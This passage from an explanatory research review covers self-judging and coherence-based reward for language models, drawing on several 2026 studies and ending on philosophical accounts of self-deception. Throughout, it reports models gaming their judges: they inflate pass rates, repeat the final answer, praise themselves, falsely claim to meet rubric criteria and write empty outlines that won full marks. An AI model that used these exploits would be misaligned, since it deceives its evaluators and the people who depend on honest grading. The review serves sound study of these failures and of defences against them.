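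Another control kept the data and the algorithm but rewarded an exact match with the true answer. The gap between pass rate and accuracy moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three points. This shows that the judge's verdicts, not preference training alone, caused the inflation. It also shows that the model could improve only a little in this format, even with perfect grading. Chandna and colleagues raised a similar objection to the study of human raters.

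### Why low accuracy leaves more to exploit

Write $a$ for accuracy, $f$ for the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ for its false-negative rate. Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

$$\text{gap} = \big[a(1-m) + (1-a)f\big] - a = (1-a)f - a\,m$$

Here $(1-a)f$ is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted by the judge, and $a\,m$ is the share that are correct but rejected. Before training, accuracy was 0.209, and the judge accepted 65.1 percent of wrong answers and 96.4 percent of correct ones. The gap between the judge's overall acceptance rate (71.6 percent) and accuracy (20.9 percent) was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.507. After training, the gap averaged 0.735.

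The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer ($f = 1$ and $m = 0$). It then equals $1 - a$, the share of wrong answers, because a judge can overstate performance only on those. This limit follows from arithmetic, since no pass rate can exceed 100 percent, although Zhou calls it a falsifiable bound. The informative result is how close training came to the limit in different settings.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | 1 − accuracy | Gap after training |
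|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed, variants of GSM8K problems | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The negative gap on TruthfulQA means the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones. High accuracy seems to offer protection, but the limits in the table are calculated from accuracy before training, so they hold only if accuracy doesn't fall.

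In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K using its own verdicts as the reward, and let it show its reasoning. Acting as judge, the model read the whole solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability it gave to "yes". At first, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90, almost matching a run that used the true answers.

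When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with many repetitions of the final answer and empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". They suggest that the model had learned to exploit the judge's tendency to answer yes. At 90 percent accuracy, the reward can exceed accuracy by at most 10 points, but that limit rises as accuracy falls.

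Including the true answer in the judge's prompt for just 1 percent of the training questions largely prevented the collapse. This still requires some labels, as did the check Shafayat and colleagues used to stop training on votes before accuracy fell.

### Errors that convince other judges

Zhou compared how often several judges accepted the model's wrong answers before and after training, to test whether the model had learned to make wrong answers look right or only to exploit one judge's quirks. The wrong answers should also fool judges that had no part in the training only in the first case.

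| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These figures come from the run with the weakest effect. Averaged over three runs, the unanimous panel's rate rose from 43.6 to 65.1 percent.

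The errors transfer, but unevenly. Llama's rate rose by only 9 points in this run. The panel also accepted 44 percent of wrong answers before any training, so part of the problem is that these judges were already poor at grading such answers. But training also produced 255 wrong answers that newly convinced all three judges, and on 117 of those questions none of the judges had accepted the model's earlier answer.

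Requiring three judges to agree helps less when they tend to accept the same wrong answers. Suppose half of the wrong answers are plausible, and each judge accepts 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept 12.5 percent. But because they tend to accept the same plausible answers, all three accept about 36 percent. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, that rises to 73 percent.

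Zhou proves a general version of this for judges that respond to a common signal of plausibility. Majority rule, or any other method of combining verdicts in which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection, cannot become stricter as wrong answers become more plausible. The real judges did share mistakes. In the run above, all three accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their mistakes had been independent.

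Training against the whole panel made matters worse. When Zhou rewarded only unanimous approval, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56 to 85 percent. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the model's own verdicts with those of three frozen models from other developers, but accuracy still collapsed in long runs.

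The result also occurred with a model other than Qwen, but not in every run. Zhou repeated the procedure five times with Gemma-3-12B as both the model in training and the judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose from 65 percent to between 81 and 86 percent while accuracy stayed near 24 percent. In the other two, neither changed significantly.

Qwen3-4B then judged the answers from two of the inflated runs and one of the others. It accepted 35 percent of the wrong answers Gemma gave before training, compared with 62 and 64 percent after training in the inflated runs and 31 percent in the other. Gemma's outputs grew longer in the inflated runs, whereas Qwen's accepted errors had become shorter, so the judges weren't simply favouring one length.

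Selection can have a similar effect without any training. For each of 120 programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs and judged them, and Zhou picked one that the model had accepted. With only one program per problem, the model's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. With 16, the gap was 59 points, although the selected programs passed the hidden tests only slightly more often (29 percent against 27). With more candidates, the model is more likely to wrongly accept at least one.

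The wording of the instructions also matters. Switching from strict to lenient instructions moved the gap for Llama-3.1-8B from −11 to +72 points on the same set of programs, so the verdicts reflected something besides correctness.

### Answering before judging

As the judge, Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9 percent of the trained model's wrong answers on 128 test questions, even when told to solve each problem itself before grading and to reject the answer if unsure.

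Zhou's alternative requires the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge can still see the model's answer, but it may accept that answer only if the two match. This cut the false-positive rate to 1.2 percent. A Llama judge improved similarly, to 3.5 percent. Hiding the model's answer until the judge had finished its own worked about as well on the full test set, where the judge accepted about 1 percent of wrong answers and 97 percent of correct ones.

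If a judge's answer doesn't depend on the model's, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions, which was about 7 percent here. The judge told to recompute the answer had a false-positive rate ten times that limit. Zhou concludes that seeing the model's answer anchored the judge, making it more likely to accept that answer even though it could have solved the problem itself.

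Anchoring is a plausible cause, but the judges may also have differed in how much calculation they did. The ordinary judge already had an instruction to solve the problem independently, but it had to finish within 256 tokens, in a format that put the score before the explanation. If the instruction to recompute left that format in place, the judge had to give its verdict before writing any calculation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that moving the explanation ahead of the score, with the grading criteria unchanged, raised a judge's exact agreement with reference scores from 43 to 52 percent.

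The remedy helped less in the programming experiment, where judges had much more room to write. When Zhou had Qwen3-8B judge the same 16 programs per problem, answering first cut the gap from 38 to 23 points. This suggests that anchoring persists even when the judge has space to think, and that the near-perfect result on GSM8K may be unusually favourable.

The judge on GSM8K also had an advantage that many self-grading models won't have. Qwen3-4B answered only about 20 percent of the questions correctly in the restricted format, but solved 93 percent when acting as an independent judge. If it had solved only 20 percent as a judge, the limit on its false-positive rate would have been about 80 percent instead of 7 percent. The actual rate would probably have been lower, because two wrong answers to the same question often differ.

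Answering first can make weak judges worse. On the programming problems, it widened the gap for Qwen3-1.7B from 59 to 64 points, because most of the model's own solutions were wrong. The method also depends on comparing answers, which is easy when they are numbers. But two good essays on the same subject won't match, and Zhou leaves such tasks to future work.

This remedy makes self-judging much more like an agreement reward, because an attempt now succeeds by matching another answer rather than by persuading the judge. It therefore rewards errors that the attempt and the judge share. If the judge treats equal percentage changes as cancelling out, it will write down 100 euros for the coat and accept every attempt that reaches 100, however poor its working.

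Zhou also trained the model using the verdicts of a judge that couldn't see the model's answer as the reward. Over two rounds and three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The reward prevented inflation, but accuracy stayed about the same. Two rounds are too few to show whether the model and its judge would eventually converge on the same answer to every question, as models trained on votes can.

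### A puzzle that is easier to check than to solve

Self-judging worked much better in an experiment by He and colleagues on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 29, one solution is 3 × 8 + 5. A solution may take many attempts to find but only one short calculation to check.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles. Both models reached higher accuracy on new puzzles with self-judging than with a reward for confidence. The share of correct solutions kept rising during training, and the researchers saw no collapse.

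The model itself supplied the reward. A prompt gave it the proposed expression, the allowed numbers and the target, and it answered True or False. The paper reports this verdict as the reward used in training and separately measures how often it was right. A program that evaluates expressions exactly evidently supplied those measurements and the reward for a comparison run with perfect grading, although the passage that mentions the program could suggest that it computed the self-graded model's reward too.

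He and colleagues still count this as an external reward because checking a solution is easier than finding one, and they argue that such rewards stay reliable as a model improves. But in their own measurements, the verdicts became less accurate around step 200, which they attribute to the model trying to exploit its judge. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50 percent. That is a low standard when the only choices are True and False, so the continued rise in correct solutions is stronger evidence that training worked.

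The result also depended on the judge's prompt. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two prompts that He and colleagues tried. A version of that model already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, improving from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent.

The puzzle leaves little room for persuasion. The judge sees only an expression, with no supporting argument, and the prompt that worked for the base model tells it to reject expressions that contain words. The puzzle also states the target, so the judge can evaluate the expression and compare the result with that number. On GSM8K, the judge must solve the problem to know the correct answer, and it can easily rely on the solution it is grading instead.

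This explanation fits both experiments, but nobody has tested it. One test would be to let the Countdown model add an argument for its solution. If the explanation is right, self-judging is safest when the verdict depends on a calculation that the answer's presentation can't influence.

### Learning to claim that the criteria are met

Open-ended questions rarely allow a calculation of that kind. Developers often use a rubric instead, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. For a question about the acidity of water, one criterion might be that the response says the pH of pure water changes with temperature. A judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

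Rubric experiments in 2026 mostly used a separate model as the judge, so they are evidence about rewarding favourable verdicts in general. They matter for self-judging because a model that grades itself against a rubric does the same task as these judges.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model against a judge and checked the judge's decisions with a panel of three leading models. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit and measured how often the whole panel rejected that credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rejection rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on scientific ones.

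The judge made fairly ordinary mistakes, giving credit when a response met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required point, or discussed a related topic. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made about one seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. With that judge, the panel rejected between 15 and 28 percent of new credits, and the share didn't grow over training.

Using a stronger judge still didn't guarantee better responses. Evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but model judges without the rubric preferred the original one. The trained model covered more of the requested points, but its responses were less accurate and less concise. Training on a rubric that mainly rewards coverage can therefore make responses worse in other ways, even when the judge applies the rubric well.

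A cruder exploit is for the response to claim that it meets the criteria. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found this on scientific questions after a common training recipe. A smaller model learned to imitate example responses written by a larger model that could see the rubric, then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75 percent of responses for claims about their own correctness or compliance.

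One task asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The response contained claims that the derivation was complete, that the argument was factual and that the text was at least 7,000 words long, and it ended with the claim that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. A response with actual formulas, from a model trained with a different recipe, received 0.648.

The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, telling it to ignore such claims and to quote text supporting each credit it gave. The average score for the first recipe fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Most of the drop came from the new verdicts, and a mechanical check of the quotations lowered the score only a little further. The judge could evidently detect that content was missing when its instructions drew attention to it.

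The original scores had also become nearly useless for further learning on many questions. On 41 percent of questions, all eight attempts received full rubric marks, so the rubric gave no attempt an advantage over the others.

The exploit probably began before reinforcement learning. The larger model had been told to maximise its rubric score, so some of its examples may have mixed real answers with claims of compliance. When the researchers removed that instruction, a different exploit appeared, in which responses were outlines that told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" or discuss some effect, without doing either. After 896 steps, a search for such outlines flagged 43 percent of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

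The recipe that produced the formulas trained the smaller model with token-by-token guidance on its own writing instead of having it imitate complete examples. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning with the same judge, the keyword search flagged only 1.7 percent of the model's responses, and regrading barely changed its score. Whether a model finds an exploit therefore depends partly on what it already tends to write.

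In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied that process by adding known biases to a judge. In one run on health questions, Qwen3-4B received a bonus of 0.5 whenever it praised its own response. It learned to praise itself, and its score on a health benchmark fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 after. The same model trained without the bonus scored 47.4.

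The model took longer to exploit some biases than others. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting a bonus for particular words at about step 116 and a bonus for self-praise at about step 478. In the early responses, self-praise tended to accompany poor answers, while the favoured words were slightly more common in good ones, so rewarding good answers discouraged self-praise and made the favoured words more frequent. In two of the eight experiments, the model never exploited the bias, perhaps because it almost never produced the relevant feature by chance.

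### Would the same errors fool people?

Zhou's results look much like those of Wen and colleagues' study of human raters, where the model also had limited opportunity to improve its accuracy. A model that grades its own answers by reading them can reward the same kind of mistake that human raters do.

But Zhou tested transfer only on other language models, which learned from similar text and may share weaknesses that people don't have. A person who works through a grade-school problem could easily find an arithmetic error that three models missed, but a hurried person might approve the solution at a glance because it is short and orderly.

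Other exploits seem much less likely to work on people. Someone who asked for a derivation would notice that the response only claimed to contain one, and repeating the final answer many times would probably make a reader suspicious. Even the regraded judge rejected many of the empty claims. These responses are persuasive only in that they won approval from the judge used in training.

A direct test would be to show people with limited time wrong answers that the model gave before and after it was trained on its own judgments, without saying which were which. If people accepted more of the later answers as correct, the model would have learned to mislead them without ever receiving a human rating.

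## Coherent labels that track the wrong thing

A judge that reads one answer at a time can approve a wrong answer because it is well presented. Coherence labelling makes that harder by choosing labels for many examples at once, so that each label has to fit the others. But the labels can fit together perfectly and still track something other than the truth, such as each statement's political leaning or a mistake that most people make.

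The best-known version is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the search that Wen and colleagues published in 2025.

### Four statements

Their smallest example asks a pretrained model to label four statements True or False:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

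Suppose the search starts by randomly labelling statement 1 True. It then picks statement 4 and labels it True, which the model rates as the more probable label. The model also rates True as more probable for statement 2, but statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, so the search tries each consistent way of labelling the pair. Labelling statement 1 False and statement 2 True fits best with the label on statement 4, so the search adopts those labels, correcting its initial mistake. It then labels statement 3 False.

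When a change lowers the score by $d$, the search still keeps it with probability $e^{-d/T}$. The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on, so the search keeps a 5-point drop 61 percent of the time at the first step and 2 percent at the thousandth.

The score is again a weighted measure of predictability minus the number of contradictions, and the weight usually starts at 50. This table uses invented probabilities to show what the score rewards.

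| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | Weighted sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first two rows have opposite labels, and neither contains a contradiction. Only the model's knowledge of what "harmless" means gives it a reason to prefer the sensible one.

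The last row is the degenerate solution, and it gets the best score here because the penalty is small next to the weight of 50. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, which is why there are four. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so they made the search repair them directly. For comparisons like these, exactly one statement in each pair has to be True, which rules out both "everything True" and "everything False".

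How much the consistency rule matters depends on the task. Without it, the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot replies, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA.

### How good the labels are

Wen and colleagues had Llama models learn from ICM's labels and compared them with models that learned from true or human labels.

| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with comparison labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
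|---|---|---|---|
| Checking GSM8K solutions | True | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | True | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better Alpaca reply | One person per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | True | 80.5% | 79.7% |

On Alpaca, ICM beat individual annotators, but the test answers were majority votes of four people. ICM was therefore better at predicting what people collectively prefer, which may or may not be the better reply. The blog task has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and human annotators scored only about 60 percent on it.

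Some of these results need qualifying because the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the true labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host the national government, and the candidate answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong. The rule forced all four to share a label, so a model that recognised just one as wrong could get the other three right without judging them separately.

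They also had trouble reproducing the search. They used the official code and settings that the original team confirmed, but the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. They would have needed true labels to stop at the peak.

Most of ICM's success on these tasks doesn't require its compute-heavy search, because simpler methods did nearly as well. In bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, then labels more with the first ones in its prompt. Bootstrapping with contradictions removed closed 83 to 100 percent of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Even random labels closed 53 to 93 percent, apparently because the examples make the task clear whatever their labels.

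Coherence still seems to matter. When Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with randomly altered ones of equal accuracy, performance fell on every task they tried. These findings are compatible because bootstrapping also chooses each label based on others, so it tends to produce coherent labels without scoring them for coherence.

### From labels to a reward

Wen and colleagues had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label which output in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They fine-tuned the same model on those labels to make a reward model, then used it to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, using production-quality human labels.

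ICM was too slow for this, so they used a variant. It splits the examples into groups and relabels each group using a copy of the model trained on the labels of all the other groups. When two labels conflict, it keeps the one with higher confidence. This variant doesn't use the total score to accept or reject changes, so it is closer to bootstrapping with a consistency rule than to the original search.

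The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. With 5,000 labels each, the human-supervised reward model was more accurate on average than the unsupervised one. It also clearly beat chance on two difficult sets of comparisons where most of the other reward models were close to guessing. In an earlier version of the experiment, which Wen and colleagues ran with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the unsupervised reward model and assistant had done better.

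The assistant can't change this reward by making its answers more alike, as it can when the reward comes from a vote among them. The labels exist before reinforcement learning begins, and most of them concern outputs that the assistant will never write again. A policy that answers every prompt with a boxed 1 gains nothing unless the reward model scores that answer highly. The risk of a degenerate solution therefore moves to the labelling stage, where the consistency rule can block it.

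Shrivastava and colleagues tested training without that separation, with the model producing new labels between updates. On training sets of about 30,000 examples, accuracy with some of their methods fell to 50 to 55 percent within two passes, much like the collapse under majority voting. Training on one fixed set of labels prevented this, as it did with majority voting.

The assistant can still find bad outputs that the reward model scores highly, just as it can with a reward model trained on people's judgements. The Claude experiment provides little evidence of how often this happened, because a third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, did the scoring. Zhou's experiments with model judges suggest that an answer that fools one such evaluator may well fool another.

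### The case for coherence

Why should fitting labels together bring them closer to the truth? *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* offers an answer based on compression. Write $a_1, \dots, a_K$ for the answers to $K$ questions. Their coherence is

$$\chi = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log_2 P(a_k \mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}) = \log_2 P(a_1,\dots,a_K)$$

where $P$ comes from the pretrained model, called the prior. The negative of $\chi$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the whole set of answers using that model's predictions. Answers that follow one rule are cheap to describe and unrelated answers are expensive. Preferring short descriptions is a standard form of regularisation, which means penalising complicated hypotheses so that a learner doesn't just memorise its examples.

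This can correct mistakes that a vote would keep. Suppose the prior gives 30 percent to the correct pair of answers to the two price questions, 96 and 198 euros. The other 70 percent is spread evenly over four wrong pairs, which combine 100 or 104 for the coat with 200 or 202 for the other item. Each wrong answer then has a probability of 35 percent, higher than the correct answer's 30 percent, so a vote on each question would choose a wrong answer. But the correct pair is more probable than any wrong pair, at 1.7 bits against 2.5, so selecting for coherence chooses it.

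The paper also proves a bound. If $N$ of the questions have known answers, then with probability $1-\delta$ the accuracy on those questions differs from the accuracy on all of them by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 known answers and $\delta = 0.05$, the difference is at most 15 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 20 bits to describe, and 45 points for one that takes 200.

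Some evidence suggests that coherence can detect what a judge misses. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and, on request, solutions that were wrong but convincing. A Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities. The honest ones scored higher when the score measured how much solutions to related problems helped predict one another. It isn't clear that this would work against deception a model learned in training.

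### What the theory assumes

The bound needs known answers, which ICM doesn't have. The paper conjectures, with a heuristic argument, that maximising coherence alone may work about as well because pretraining has already supplied the supervision. The paper does prove an optimality result, but it concerns a lower limit on accuracy in unusually bad cases and doesn't imply that coherence works better than other kinds of regularisation in practice.

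ICM also maximises a slightly different quantity from $\chi$. It predicts each label from all the others, whereas $\chi$ predicts each answer only from those before it. Suppose a model gives a probability of 99 percent to two claims both being False and 1 percent to both being True. Each label predicts the other perfectly in both cases, so mutual predictability is the same for both, but joint probability is 99 times higher for "both False". The two quantities should nearly agree when there are many weakly related examples, but the proofs don't apply directly to ICM.

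The most important assumption is about the prior. Coherence helps if the true answers have a short description under the pretrained model. According to the paper, their description must at least be shorter than that of an average set of answers drawn from that model, or the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false.

That condition isn't enough when there are no known answers. Suppose the prior gives 50 percent to the pair 100 and 200, which follows the "equal percentages cancel" rule, 30 percent to the correct pair, and 2 percent to each of ten others. The correct pair takes 1.7 bits to encode and the average pair takes 2.1, so the condition holds. But choosing the most coherent pair still selects 100 and 200, which takes only 1 bit. The correct pair won in the earlier example because the errors were scattered, but here most of the errors come from one shared misconception.

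In the theorem, accuracy means agreement with answers drawn from the process that generated the data. For a pretrained language model, that process is largely people writing. A guarantee of accuracy in this sense is therefore a guarantee of matching the answers that process produces, including the wrong ones.

A model's answers can also become coherent in a way unrelated to correctness. In a demonstration that the researchers call lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones while seeing its other answers. After 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers had taken on the tone of the emotional ones, with photosynthesis described as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

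### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task that ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The model's only instruction was to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

A person who loves poems about the sun could convey that preference with a few labelled examples. ICM can't discover it, because it is unrelated to what the pretrained model has learned about good poetry. ICM's labels may be coherent, but they would follow some other idea of quality. This matters for any reward meant to reflect a particular person's or company's wishes. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to write the instructions and check how the model interprets them.

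### Stress tests

The sun-poem task has no signal for the search to find. It is more worrying when the signal is there but something else stands out more. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, along with unbalanced data and questions with no definite answer.

They didn't test full ICM, or any method that fine-tunes a model on its own labels. The most similar method they tested was bootstrapped prompting, which needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. Most of the others were linear probes, which score a statement by projecting the model's internal activations onto a single direction. For some probes, they found that direction without labels. For another, they used labelled comparisons of numbers and hoped the direction would carry over to harder tasks.

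To test salience, the researchers showed the model one correct and one incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem, and added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion presumably stood out most to the model.

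Naming the property in the prompt didn't reliably produce labels that tracked it. When the prompt asked whether statements in a political dataset were factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the labels from most methods matched toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception on the comments but not on the political statements.

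Unbalanced data had mixed effects. Two of the unsupervised probes did at least as well as usual when every GSM8K solution in the training set was wrong, but much worse when every solution was right. A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which installed malware. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, every method but one ranked a randomly chosen malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one at most 75 percent of the time. The exception, the probe trained on number comparisons, reached 87 percent with Llama 3.1 70B but only 67 percent with the 8B model.

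Such data might be especially difficult for full ICM. The commands don't come in contradictory pairs, so no consistency rule would prevent it from labelling every command safe. Those labels would be perfectly predictable and 99 percent accurate, but they would miss every attack.

The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims, for example about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. The researchers measured how much of the total spread in scores came from the mathematics. A result of 50 percent means the method was equally confident about both kinds of claim. No method without labels for the task itself reached 60 percent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add in a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that bootstrapped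 prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

They tried two remedies, but neither worked reliably across the tests. One combined an unsupervised probe with labelled examples from an easy task, which might rule out irrelevant features. The other pooled many probes, in the hope that some would follow the truth. One kind of pooled probe followed factual accuracy on the political statements but failed to separate explicitness from toxicity in the comments.

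### Human error without a human rater

Coherent labels can track people's beliefs. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, deliberately used ICM to produce such labels. They told a model which group to represent, such as the people of a country or the supporters of an American party, and let ICM label survey questions with that group's likely answers. The model then used these labels as examples when predicting the group's answers to new questions.

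On a survey covering many countries, Llama 3.1 70B predicted the most common answer 71.7 percent of the time with ICM's labels and 71.2 percent with the real ones. On American political questions, the figures were 81.9 and 81.0 percent. With labels that were equally accurate but less coherent, the model did about eight points worse on both. ICM brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and made predictions for Brazil worse.

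This shows that coherence can be used to recover what a group thinks without asking any of its members. It isn't evidence of error, because nobody is wrong about their own opinions. But false beliefs can also be consistent with each other. A model that has read many confident statements that a rise and a fall of the same percentage cancel out could predict the label on one such claim from the labels on the others.

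Truth and popular belief mostly agree. Suppose people are right about 95 of 100 claims. Labelling by truth and labelling by belief then give the same result on those 95, so which of the two the labels follow depends on which labels for the other five are easier for the pretrained model to predict. If the popular ones are easier, a reward model trained on the labels will reward an assistant for wrongly saying that the coat costs 100 euros. The assistant would end up repeating a common mistake, much as a sycophantic model repeats a user's, even though no rater expressed a view.

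*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about training by feedback. In its example, a system answers questions about the weather, and its developers can check the rainfall but not the sunshine. The system could learn to report its own best estimate or whatever its evaluators would conclude. If the evaluators are right throughout training, both strategies earn full reward, and no training method that depends only on the system's behaviour can guarantee that it learns to report its own estimate. The theorem doesn't cover a search over labels, but that search faces a similar ambiguity.

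The blog task is the best evidence that coherence isn't confined to human judgement, since ICM's labels led to far higher accuracy than people achieved, but the evidence there was in the text and people were just bad at reading it. ICM also did nearly as well as true labels on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, but that test is less direct than it looks. Besides the leak in the consistency rule, the misconceptions are famous and widely corrected in writing, so labels that followed what well-informed people say would score just as well. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect such methods to work where a consistent and salient human belief is wrong, and the professor's effect on the GSM8K labels somewhat supports that worry.

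For groups that the model knows little about, Mahbub and colleagues propose asking people about the questions on which the labels are least certain. This worked better than asking about the same number of arbitrary questions. It is unlikely to catch a popular misconception, because the labels on one would be easy to predict from the rest, so the method would not select those questions. Even if people were asked about them, many would confirm the mistake.

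## Is it self-deception?

When a model grades itself, it can approve its own mistakes, which can look like self-deception. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) uses similar language, describing a model's majority answers as its "internal beliefs", which training on votes can reinforce even when they are wrong. Whether this is self-deception depends on how the term is defined, and philosophers disagree about that.

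### Two accounts

The traditional account treats self-deception as lying to oneself. A liar knows the truth and intentionally gets someone else to believe the opposite, so a self-deceiver would have to be both the liar and the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two resulting paradoxes. The person would have to believe something and its opposite at once, and fall for a trick while knowing it was a trick.

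Defenders of this account usually divide the mind or spread the process over time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, Donald Davidson held that a person can believe two contradictory propositions, without believing a contradiction, if the two beliefs stay apart. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a process spread over time, an official destroys the records of a crime and creates false ones, expecting to forget having done so. A year later the official has forgotten, reads the false records and sincerely believes they show innocence.

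Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that ordinary cases need neither the intention nor the contrary belief. A man who wants his wife to be faithful may explain away good evidence of an affair without ever believing that she is having one. Mele gives four conditions that are together enough for someone to acquire a belief through self-deception:

1. The belief is false.
2. A motive biases how the person treats the relevant evidence.
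3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and not by some freak route.
4. The person's evidence favours the opposite belief.

Mele illustrates the second condition with an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read the same article warning that caffeine could cause disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while consumption made much less difference among the men. When the reported danger was modest, the gap among the women disappeared. The heavy consumers may have just looked harder for flaws in an unwelcome article, which they could do without planning to deceive themselves.

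Critics replied that this account misses the inner conflict typical of self-deception. Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, added that the person must consciously believe there is a significant chance they are wrong, and must have reached their belief through reflection that they mistakenly regard as properly directed.

### What a trained model would have to show

These accounts lead to three conditions that researchers could look for in a model.

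| Condition | Traditional account | Mele's account | Possible evidence in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represented truth | The person knows or believes the truth | Not needed, but the evidence must favour the truth | The model's activations or working contain the right answer |
| Contrary belief | Needed | Needed | The wrong answer also guides what the model does elsewhere |
| Cause | An intention to deceive oneself | A motive that biases the treatment of evidence | Changing only the reward changes how the model treats the same evidence |

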